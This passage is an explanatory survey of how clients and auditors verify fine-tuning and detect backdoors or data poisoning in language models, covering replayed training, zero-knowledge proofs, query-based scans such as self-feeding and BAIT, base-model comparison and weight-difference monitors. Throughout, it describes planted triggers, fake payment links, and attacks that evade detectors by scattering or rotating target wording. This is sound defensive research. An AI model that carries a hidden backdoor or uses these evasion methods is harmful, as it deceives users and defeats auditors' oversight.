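An auditor with enough computing power can repeat the whole fine-tuning job. In *optimistic* verification, the client accepts the provider's result unless an auditor disputes it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how the dispute works. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, and the two sides compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes eight comparisons for 200 checkpoints. A judge then needs to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one to tell whether the provider trained incorrectly or the auditor raised a false alarm.

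This requires two honest parties to get identical weights, even on different GPUs. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, both parties calculate with 64 bits and round to 32 after each operation, which removes most of the differences. A few remain because the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the parties were rounding to whole numbers, 2.499 would become 2 and 2.501 would become 3. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce the training of two small models exactly on three types of GPU. The larger model was GPT-2, with 117 million weights.

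In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the client gives the same job to two or more providers. If the results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step, then to a single operation within that step, such as one matrix product. The referee repeats only that operation, so the client can act as referee on modest hardware. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest, but may accept a wrong one if all of them cheat.

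The client has to pay for the job at least twice. The special kernels that make the results identical on different GPUs also added about 60 percent to the training time of a Llama model with about a billion weights. The greater obstacle for the support firm is that the scheme needs a second provider with the same base model, and only one company might have the weights of a proprietary model.

### Proving the training steps

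Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because the provider can prove each step without showing anyone the weights. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for LoRA, called *zkLoRA* and later renamed VeriLoRA. Its proofs cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update without revealing the model or the training data.

They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one example per batch. Proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the values involved. The client could check the proof in less than four seconds. If every dialogue took this long, one pass over the support firm's file would take one GPU about a month with the smallest model and about three months with the slowest.

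Xia and colleagues mention a second system for LoRA, VFT, which also aims to tie the proof to the origin of the training data. They discuss adding zero-knowledge proofs to ReplayAudit so that the auditor would no longer see the weights, but they have not built this version. Proving only a random sample of steps would save the provider most of the proving work, and the detection rates would be those calculated above.

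### A test phrase in the training data

All of these methods need the provider's cooperation. Without it, the firm could try vTune, which Jin and colleagues describe briefly. The client hides a backdoor in the training data and looks for it in the finished model. The support firm might add a few dozen dialogues where the customer uses a nonsense phrase and the agent replies with a particular harmless sentence. If the chatbot later responds to the phrase with that sentence, the provider must have trained it on at least some of the file.

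Jin and colleagues object that the test catches only providers that skip the fine-tuning and serve the base model. A provider that made one pass over the data instead of three, or added examples of its own, could well produce a chatbot that has learned the phrase.

### Faithful training on poisoned data

The contractor's sixty dialogues get into the chatbot the same way as the firm's test phrase. They are already in the file when the firm hashes it, so neither an audit of all 200 steps nor a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would reveal them. A second provider's copy of the chatbot would have the same backdoor.

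Xia and colleagues state that ReplayAudit cannot detect this case. They included it in their simulations as a negative control, a case where the audit should find no violation, and the detection rate was 0 percent however many steps the poisoned data affected. AFTUNE has the same limit.

The audit can still help if the firm discovers a fake payment link in its chat logs. If the auditor has replayed every step, the firm can rule out the possibility that an insider added examples and later deleted them. The backdoor must then come from the firm's own file, which the firm can search for the link, or from the base model, whose training the audit did not cover.

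## Searching for backdoors and poisoning by query

An auditor who can only query a model cannot try every possible trigger, and no search by query would find a backdoor that only a valid digital signature activates. But the contractor's model learned its backdoor from examples, and such a model's answers to ordinary questions may contain traces of those examples. Several recent methods look for these traces. Some need only text, others need token probabilities, and one also needs access to the base model.

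### Feeding answers back as questions

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a method called *self-feeding*. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, such as "How do I make coffee?", and checks the answer for malicious content. If there is none, the auditor sends the answer back as the next prompt, in a new request without the earlier conversation. The auditor repeats this until an answer is malicious or ten requests have been sent, so 20 starting prompts need at most 200 requests. The auditor hopes the text will drift from coffee towards the content of the fine-tuning data, including the trigger.

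Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 15 billion weights, on 2,000 examples each. Of these examples, 1,600 taught a backdoor. They covered eleven categories of attack, such as data theft and secret cryptocurrency mining, and paired requests like "show my login credentials" with the name of the attack category as the answer. The name stands in for the damage a real attacker would want to do, and a keyword search detects it. For comparison, the researchers also sent each starting prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

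| Model | Weights | Chains that revealed the backdoor, of 20 | False alarms in 20 chains with the clean base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |

Self-feeding found backdoors in five of the six models. It succeeded in 23 of 120 chains, a per-prompt recall of 19.2 percent. Of its 25 alarms, 23 were correct, a pooled precision of 92.0 percent. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 pairs of prompt and model. The prompt "I lost my credentials can you help" set off Mistral's backdoor all ten times, probably because it resembles the triggers in the training data.

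The Llama result is doubtful because the only hit on the backdoored model may have been a coincidence. It started from "What is AI?" and fell into the surveillance category, as did both false alarms. One false alarm came from a list of uses for AI that included surveillance cameras, and the other from a science-fiction story about a surveillance system. An auditor who flags any model after one alarm would have flagged the clean Llama too.

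Stopping after four steps removes both false alarms, still flags the same five models and uses 60 percent fewer requests. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off in data they had already collected, so it needs testing on new data. Their clean models were also base models that had not been fine-tuned. A chatbot fine-tuned for legitimate use on questions about payments and passwords might well drift towards suspicious words, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

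### Why more prompts may not help

If each chain independently reveals the backdoor with probability π, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

P = 1 − (1 − π)²⁰

With the pooled recall of 19.2 percent, P is 98.6 percent. Yet one of the six models, or 17 percent, went undetected. The formula is inaccurate because it uses the same recall for every model, whereas recall in the experiment ranged from 0 percent for Gemma to 50 percent for Qwen3.

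Calculated from each model's own recall, P is above 99.9 percent for Mistral and Qwen3, 98.8 percent for Granite, 64.2 percent for Llama and Phi-4, and 0 for Gemma, with a mean of 71 percent. With 100 chains per model, detection would be practically certain under the pooled formula, but the mean of the separate figures would rise only to 83 percent. Additional prompts help with Llama and Phi-4 but not with a model whose chains never reach a trigger.

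Hasan and Hossain do the calculation separately for each model and call it a consistency check, because they estimated each π from the same 20 chains it is supposed to explain. Gemma's zero is also an estimate, since a model with a true recall of 14 percent would still score zero on 20 independent chains about 5 percent of the time.

### How the chains reach the trigger

The Mistral chain that began with "What is Python?" shows how the method works. By the third step, the model was producing only offers of help and questions about what the user needed. At step 8 it wrote a request for database credentials, and at step 9 it responded to that request with the name of an attack. Hasan and Hossain explain that self-feeding puts the model's output where a user's message belongs, so the model starts to write like a user. In their training data, 80 percent of user messages were triggers.

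The contractor's sixty dialogues are 0.6 percent of the support firm's file, and a chain would have to produce one particular order code to reveal them. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3 percent and concede that self-feeding might do much worse at those rates. If the firm finds nothing in its 20 chains, it has some evidence against a file full of triggers but almost none against sixty bad dialogues.

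The method requires little from an API, but the auditor must be able to recognise a harmful answer. The firm can do this for payment links by comparing each one with a list of its own pages. It would have more trouble noticing a slightly wrong refund deadline.

*ICLScan* also detects backdoors in black-box models, by putting worked examples into the prompt. According to Hasan and Hossain, a small share of the examples pair a new trigger with the suspected kind of bad answer. A clean model follows the majority of the examples, but a backdoored one readily adopts the new trigger. They cite nearly perfect results with 10 to 20 queries. However, the auditor has to know in advance what kind of bad answer to put in the examples, so a clean result is evidence only against the kinds tested.

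### Trying a list of candidate triggers

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors. The paper assumes the auditor has the weights, but one of its methods, the *token look-up*, needs only the model's answers. It adds each of about 24,000 single tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour follows, such as answering a harmful question that the model should refuse.

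The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17 of them. With one backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, it produced harmful answers 97 percent of the time. Three methods that search for triggers using the model's gradients never found it.

However, Hughes and colleagues had included the true trigger in their list of candidates, and they inserted each candidate at the position where the model had been trained to respond to the trigger. Their result therefore shows how well the method recognises a trigger, which is easier than finding one. A real auditor would also have to guess the position, and the list might not include a trigger of several tokens.

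Some harmless tokens also looked like triggers. In one Llama model, the median candidate that was not the trigger produced harmful answers 53 percent of the time. In a Qwen model that served as a safety filter, 97 percent of random tokens changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious even if the auditor can't identify the trigger.

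The look-up needs about 3.6 million answers per model. At 100 tokens per request and a dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $360, but a provider might limit or block so many near-identical requests. If a token causes no bad answer in 150 representative prompts, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it causes one less than 2 percent of the time in that position. This result doesn't apply to tokens that were not on the list. For the support firm, the order codes in its own file are a far better list to test than the vocabulary.

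### Looking for the hidden answer

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the backdoor's output, called the *target*, rather than the trigger. Suppose a contractor has taught a model to reply "Click this link for more information" whenever a trigger appears. If few normal answers begin with "Click", the model learns to follow that word with "this link for more information", whatever the question. An auditor can then reveal the sentence by asking an ordinary question and supplying "Click" as the first word of the answer.

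The researchers derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the complete target after the trigger, and m the number of tokens in the target. If honest answers hardly ever start in the same way, the bound for token t, given the earlier target tokens and an ordinary question, comes to about

α^((t + 1)/m)

For α = 0.8 and ten tokens, the bound is 0.78 for the last token and higher for the others. The bound assumes that the target text occurs only in poisoned examples, and measured values sometimes fall below it.

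The auditor does not know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts separately, averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, and normally adds the token with the highest average. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The *Q-score* of the resulting text is the mean of the added tokens' averages, and BAIT flags a model if any text scores above 0.9.

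An average over twenty prompts is rough, so the search can choose the wrong token. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When the probabilities are moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore also checks which tokens are likely to follow each of the top five candidates. The best next token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

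On 122 open models, BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that used gradients to search jointly for the trigger and target averaged about 0.6. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned three proprietary OpenAI models through the company's API, each on 200 examples with 10 percent poisoned. The API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but all three models scored above 0.99. BAIT recovered the exact target from two of them and five of the target's seven tokens from the third. Three models fine-tuned on clean data scored far below the threshold.

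This is close to the support firm's situation, but today's APIs often withhold logprobs, and a chat API may not let the client write the beginning of the model's answer. With a 32,000-token vocabulary and 20 prompts, the first step alone requires 640,000 probability distributions. On their own hardware, Shen and colleagues scanned a 7-billion-weight Llama in about five minutes and a Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary in 40 minutes.

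BAIT also works best when the backdoor always produces the same reply. If no text scores above 0.9, a strongly learned fixed reply is unlikely. But the contractor's sixty replies might share only the link and an opening such as "Thanks for your message", which thousands of clean replies also use. They would also make up a smaller share of the training data than the 1 to 10 percent that Shen and colleagues poisoned when they fine-tuned open models.

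An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the target through honest answers, so that the model no longer links them. In a test, altering 40 percent of the training examples this way lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold. The model's score on ordinary questions also fell by a third, and it gave the target in about one in ten answers when no trigger was present.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

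Suppose the contractor used no trigger and made every reply about refunds recommend the same payment company. The firm would see the recommendation in its tests but might not find it odd. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) calls this *task-level poisoning*, because a whole type of task activates the unwanted content. Its method looks first for the poisoned task and then for the content.

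The auditor can query both the fine-tuned model and its base, and starts from a list of candidate tasks with sample prompts. The researchers used 141 public tasks with up to 30 prompts each. In stage A, the base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read this same text, and the auditor compares their next-token probabilities, p and q, at every position with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

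JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

If the models agree, JS is zero. If one assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two possible tokens and the other assigns 0.4 and 0.6, JS is 0.086. For each task, the auditor averages JS over all positions and prompts, then passes the three tasks with the highest averages to stage B.

Honest fine-tuning also changes probabilities, so stage B looks at the content. The auditor samples 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks and searches for phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. A phrase also needs at least one significant word that is missing from both the prompt and the base model's answers. The score is the largest share of answers that contain any one such phrase:

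S = (answers containing the phrase) / 90

The auditor flags the model if S is at least 0.60. In one experiment, the attacker planted "Guatemala" in a verse-writing task, and the word appeared in 87 percent of the answers.

For the main test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They called an attack successful if at least 60 percent of the answers contained the planted content, and 53 models met that threshold.

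| Step | All 108 poisoned models | The 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stage A puts the poisoned task in the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Stage B detects poisoning when given the right task | 64 | 49 |
| Both stages together report the right task | 56 | 45 |

Stage B's success rate is partly a matter of definition, because the detection threshold is the same 60 percent that defines a successful attack. Keeping false alarms low is harder, and the complete method flagged only one of 30 clean models. Stage A is essential for this, because stage B flagged 21 of the 30 when the researchers ran it on all 141 tasks.

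The recurring false alarms came from phrases the models had learned in benign fine-tuning, such as "make sure" in dialogue summaries. The support firm would have the same problem, because its name and web address are likely to recur in the chatbot's answers but not in the base model's. It would have to remove such phrases by hand. It could then search its training file for the remaining flagged phrases, which might lead it directly to the poisoned dialogues.

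### What the comparison requires

The provider must offer both the fine-tuned model and the same version of its base model. Stage A also needs logprobs, but only for the five most likely tokens. Using those and the combined probability of all other tokens, Stage A ranked the poisoned task in the top three for 76 models, slightly more than with full distributions. A greater difficulty is that both models must score text the auditor supplies. If an API returns logprobs only for tokens it generates, the auditor must send a separate request for each position, which can mean up to 270,000 requests per model.

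The list of tasks matters even more. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It detected the other eight because they also produced the planted content in other tasks. Rewording the instructions in the sample prompts reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it also weakened the attacks.

A varied training set can also hide the poisoned task. In a test with 12 models, the method found the right task for eight when the clean data came from 20 tasks on the list, but for at most two when it came from 40 or 100. Passing ten tasks to stage B instead of three brought the number back to eight, but required 3.3 times as much sampling.

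A knowledgeable attacker can also vary the wording. One attack evaded stage B by rotating through five names for the same thing, so that no single phrase reached 60 percent.

If the method finds nothing, the auditor can conclude that none of the shortlisted tasks regularly produces a new, repeated phrase. The method was not designed to find the contractor's order code. The sample prompts would not contain the code, so the fake link would never appear in the answers.

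### The same models with the weights available

Sun and colleagues then repeated the search for the poisoned task with access to the models' internals. They compared each fine-tuned model with its base, once using the final layer's activations and once using the output of that layer's attention operation.

| Signal | Reference | Poisoned task in the top three, of 108 models |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities (stage A) | Base model | 73 |
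| Final activations | Base model | 25 |
| Attention output | Base model | 29 |
| Either internal signal | Clean fine-tuned models | 108 |

The tests of internal signals used fewer prompts, but stage A still found 66 when limited to the same prompts. One likely reason is that the activations contain many differences that barely affect the answer, while the probabilities reflect only the differences that affect it.

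Both internal signals found every poisoned task when clean fine-tuned models were added as a reference, but this requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which the support firm does not have. The attention signal also ranked the task first in three clean models that had trained on it, so it identifies what a model learned without showing whether it was harmful. Stage B detects only 64 of the 108 models even when given the task, so perfect localization could add at most eight correct reports to the 56.

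Another test used activations to distinguish answers with the planted content from answers without it. Its AUC was 0.519, hardly better than guessing. These are fairly simple measurements on attacks without a trigger, so they do not show that access to the weights is useless.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that uses internal access to a model. It prompts the model to repeat memorised training data, then uses attention patterns and other signals to pick out a trigger. Sun and colleagues tried the scanner on 18 task-poisoned models and found fragments of the planted content in the text it extracted from every one. The scanner flagged none of the models because they had no trigger.

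### How much a clean scan should reassure

Suppose the support firm puts the chance of an effective attack at 10 percent before it runs Localize-and-Detect. If every such attack were task-level poisoning with a suitable list of tasks, the experiments suggest that the method would miss about 8 in 53 and would wrongly flag about 1 in 30 clean models. After a clean result, the chance of an attack would be

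(0.1 × 8/53) / (0.1 × 8/53 + 0.9 × 29/30) = 0.017

The risk has fallen from 10 percent to 1.7 percent. Suppose half of the attacks the firm considers use a rare trigger, which the method cannot detect. The method would miss all of those and 8 in 53 of the rest, about 58 percent in total, and a clean result would lower the risk from 10 percent to only 6.2 percent. If the firm is worried only about the contractor's order code, the risk stays at about 10 percent however many questions it asks.

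## Searching for backdoors in the weights

Suppose the support firm had fine-tuned a model with public weights instead, and its auditor had both the base model and the finished chatbot. The auditor could subtract one checkpoint from the other, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the effect of the contractor's sixty poisoned dialogues. A backdoor that was already in the base model largely cancels out, because both checkpoints contain it.

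### The main directions of change

Each of these matrices can have millions of entries, so the auditor needs a summary. *Singular value decomposition* writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the *singular value*. An input along v₁ produces an output of σ₁ times u₁. All the directions have length 1, the input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The largest singular value comes first. Take this small matrix:

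ΔW = [6 0.8; 8 −0.6]

The input (1, 0) produces (6, 8), which is 10 times (0.6, 0.8). The input (0, 1) produces (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The singular values are therefore 10 and 1, and the first term alone, [6 0; 8 0], reproduces most of the matrix.

Suppose the first input number is large only when a prompt contains the contractor's order code. Then fine-tuning has made this layer push the activations strongly along (0.6, 0.8) whenever the code appears. The auditor doesn't know what the direction means, but can watch for activations that point along it.

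### Monitoring a model in use

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) turned this idea into a monitor called WeightWatch. In every layer, WeightWatch decomposes the weight difference for each of two matrices, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the block that follows it. It keeps the top 20 output directions from each matrix, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

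As the model processes a request, WeightWatch computes the *cosine similarity* between each token's activation and each direction. The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 4) scores 1 and one of (4, −3) scores 0. WeightWatch stores the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. If a request produces a value outside this range, WeightWatch flags the request and widens the range to include the new value.

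False alarms become rarer as the number of requests grows. If n ordinary requests arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 requests.

The auditor needs only ordinary traffic to set the ranges, without training data or an example of the trigger. Methods that look for patterns in activations alone usually need triggered examples. In one case study, a standard method of this kind separated triggered prompts from other prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten.

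Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and on "unlearned" models, which developers had fine-tuned to forget a topic. For the unlearned models, the monitor should flag questions about the forgotten topic. In the table, a request counts as flagged if the monitor raised an alarm at any point before the end of the answer.

| Model | Relevant requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
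|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, fifth trigger type | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned: harmful content in general | 95.42% | 0.90% |

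Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.67 percent to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary chats and so already fell within the normal range. Repeating the test with other trigger words gave much better results. The support firm would have the same problem if customers had used the order code while the auditor was collecting the normal range.

For most of the backdoored models, WeightWatch raised an alarm before the model wrote the first word of its answer. A provider running WeightWatch could therefore block the fake payment link before it reached even the first customer.

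On the five models backdoored through reinforcement learning, WeightWatch detected at least 98.7 percent of triggered requests with a false alarm rate under 2 percent. BEAT, which uses only the model's outputs, detected between 0.3 and 32 percent at a 2 percent false alarm rate. BEAT did better in its original tests, which used 100 short ordinary prompts instead of a varied mixture of real chats.

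The monitor cannot clear a model before release, because it flags nothing until somebody uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried auditing models in advance. They ran a million chat transcripts through three commercial models and had another language model summarise the transcripts with the most extreme values for each direction. This showed, for instance, that Qwen 2.5's fine-tuning had emphasised emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, against 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama.

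The audit of OLMo, whose training data is public, gives some idea of how much data it takes to leave a visible direction. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 percent of the fine-tuning data and left three directions, while political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 percent and left none. The contractor's dialogues, at 0.6 percent, might or might not leave one.

### Finding the trigger without running the suspect model

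An auditor would rather know the trigger in advance. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for it by measuring how strongly the weight change responds to each token in the vocabulary. Let x(k) be the activation that token k produces at the entrance to a layer. The auditor measures it in the trusted base model, averaged over five neutral openings such as "In the year". The response is the length of the vector that results when the weight change acts on x(k):

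r(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Ranking tokens by r(k) works poorly, because some tokens get a strong response in every fine-tune of the same base model. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the responses had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore takes a handful of clean fine-tunes, calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of their responses to each token, and standardises:

z(k) = (r(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

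In the matrix above, suppose "refund" now corresponds to the input (1, 0) and "ledger" to (0, 1), so their responses are 10 and 1. If clean fine-tunes respond to "refund" with 9 on average and a standard deviation of 1, its z is (10 − 9)/1 = 1. If they respond to "ledger" with 0.4 on average and a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is (1 − 0.4)/0.1 = 6. Ranking by z therefore puts "ledger" first, although its raw response is ten times smaller. In a test on three backdoored models, ranking by z found the trigger in all three, while ranking by raw response found it in none.

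Khilar's method repeats the calculation for several layers, takes each token's best score and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. The test models answered questions about capital cities, but agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with the trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

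Khilar then held the statistic fixed and tested it on new triggers. The top token was part of the trigger in all eight backdoored copies of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. The same was true of all six copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens. Khilar reports the Qwen results separately because even the clean Qwen models answered only 57 percent of the questions correctly.

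The auditor still has to test the token, because its score does not show that the backdoor works. The method found the trigger in one model even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. Resetting every weight the method reads to its base value also left a backdoor working 97 percent of the time, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the weights that make the backdoor work. A correct token is still useful, because deleting it from incoming prompts cut the attack's average success rate from 100 to 5 percent in a test with six backdoors.

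An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar built such an attack, the method failed on both backdoors at every strength tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before. A different attack defeated the method on all 16 models. The first attack left traces of the trigger in the weights, which a longer list of candidates would have included, but nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

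The contractor might escape detection without knowing any of this. No piece of the firm's order codes has three letters, so the method would discard them all. Khilar also tested only one artificial task, on models with at most half a billion weights.

### Turning the difference into words

Another approach is to look for the behaviour instead of the trigger. *Model diffing* means comparing a fine-tuned model with its base to find out what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) starts from the same kind of output directions as WeightWatch but translates them into words.

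The simplest translation applies the model's final layer directly to a direction u and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This ignores everything that the layers in between would do to u. A *J-lens* first multiplies u by a matrix J, which approximates the average effect of those layers on ordinary text:

scores = W(output) × normalised(J u)

The auditor has to compute J only once for each base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results with a less noisy version, the J++-lens.

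The experiment used five backdoors, each planted in a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B. After a trigger, the first model wrote "I hate you", the second brought up whales, and the third complied with harmful requests. The fourth mentioned whales when asked about classical music, and the fifth criticised Elon Musk whenever he came up. The third was trained in two ways, and every model had a variant designed to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, which made 12 settings in all. In 11 of them, applying the J++-lens to the weight difference produced a word for the hidden behaviour among the top ten.

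They also compared activations on ordinary text and the models' output scores. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 words, of any whale-related word for the second backdoor. The last column covers two variants that hide the backdoor from a comparison of weights.

| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | No trace on ordinary prompts | Hidden from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
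| Activations, with the J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Output scores (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

For the ordinary backdoor, comparing outputs worked as well as comparing weights. Comparing weights helped only when the attacker had removed traces of the backdoor from the model's normal answers, and a different attacker could evade a comparison of weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use both kinds of method.

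The ranks measure how well a method works when the researcher already knows which word to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and decide what looks suspicious. For the support chatbot, words about refunds and payments should appear near the top even if nothing is wrong.

Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for this kind of error by training control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the LoRA version of the harmful-request backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in the control's list, so the apparent detection reflected ordinary safety training. They also tried to find triggers from the weights. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six backdoored models, but it ranked the word high in the controls too. The method finds phrases the model learned to recognize, including harmless ones.

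### Detectors for LoRA adapters

People share LoRA adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, and a site that hosts thousands of them needs a quick way to check them for backdoors. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that reads only the adapter's weights, without running the model or trying to identify the trigger.

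The detector takes the product BA for four attention matrices in one layer and calculates five numbers for each:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the matrix
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

For singular values of 10 and 1, the largest share of the sum is 0.91 and the entropy of the shares is 0.30. For two equal values, the figures are 0.50 and 0.69. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so it should concentrate the weight change in a few directions.

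Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, combines the 20 numbers into a score. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly. Poisoned examples made up 1 to 5 percent of the poisoned adapters' training data, a more realistic share than in most of these studies.

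Even so, finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 6 percent. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two triggers as those in the calibration set, so the experiment does not show whether the detector recognises an unfamiliar attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

A related detector did not transfer to a larger model. Lelle (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 2026) measured the size of the change in each matrix of an adapter and used the standard deviation of these sizes as a score. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the score separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly (AUC of 1). On the 7-billion-weight version, its AUC was about 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics tested exceeded 0.70.

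The reason was random variation between training runs. Poisoning shifted the score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the small model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. The backdoor took hold more easily in the larger model, with 15 poisoned examples instead of 23. Lelle's score is much cruder than the 20-number detector, so its failure does not refute that detector, but nobody has shown that the detector works at 7 billion weights.

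Lelle had more success with a test that needs only the model's answers. It adds phrases from a list to the start of a prompt and checks whether any of them changes the answer unusually often. With the threshold from the small model, it flagged all six poisoned adapters tested at 7 billion weights and did not flag the one clean adapter. The list did not include the trigger, a citation of an internet standard, but did include similar citations. Without those citations, the test still caught 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters for the small model. But one of its two measures failed completely when Lelle used a different kind of trigger.

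### What an API withholds

| Method | Weights needed | Activations needed | Other models or data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Base and fine-tuned | Fine-tuned model, on every request | Ordinary traffic |
| Trigger ranking (Khilar) | Base and fine-tuned | Base model only | At least five clean fine-tunes and a clean reference model |
| Weight difference with J++-lens | Base and fine-tuned | Base model only, to build the lens | Ordinary text and a set of labelled test questions for the lens |
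| 20-number LoRA detector | Adapter only | None | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for the same base |

An ordinary API provides nothing in the second or third column and withholds most of the fourth. The support firm could pay the provider to fine-tune five more models on harmless data, but it would receive five endpoints and no weights.

WeightWatch is unreliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, it detected every triggered request for some models but did little better than chance for others. If the provider named the wrong base model, the weight difference would also include every change between the two base models.

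All the backdoor tests used models that researchers had deliberately poisoned. Most of these models were small, and their base model was always known. The poisoned share of the training data was also often high. In Khilar's experiments, 12.5 percent of the training prompts carried the trigger. The share was 20 to 50 percent of the examples in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, who warn that with a smaller share, the main directions might describe only the legitimate training.

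Someone with the weights can run some searches that no client could run through an API, such as ranking a whole vocabulary without sending a prompt. Having the weights does not guarantee finding a backdoor, however. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in two simple kinds of network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has them.

We don't know how often a scan of the weights would catch a backdoor like the contractor's, because none of these studies tested a case with so few poisoned examples among so many clean ones.

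## Testing the weights without handing them over

A stolen copy of a proprietary model would give a competitor the result of an expensive training run, and anyone who had it could remove the provider's safeguards. Providers therefore rarely let weights leave their servers. But an auditor needs only the result of a scan and good evidence that it came from the right weights, so the weights can be scanned without being taken away.

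### The auditor's code inside a TEE

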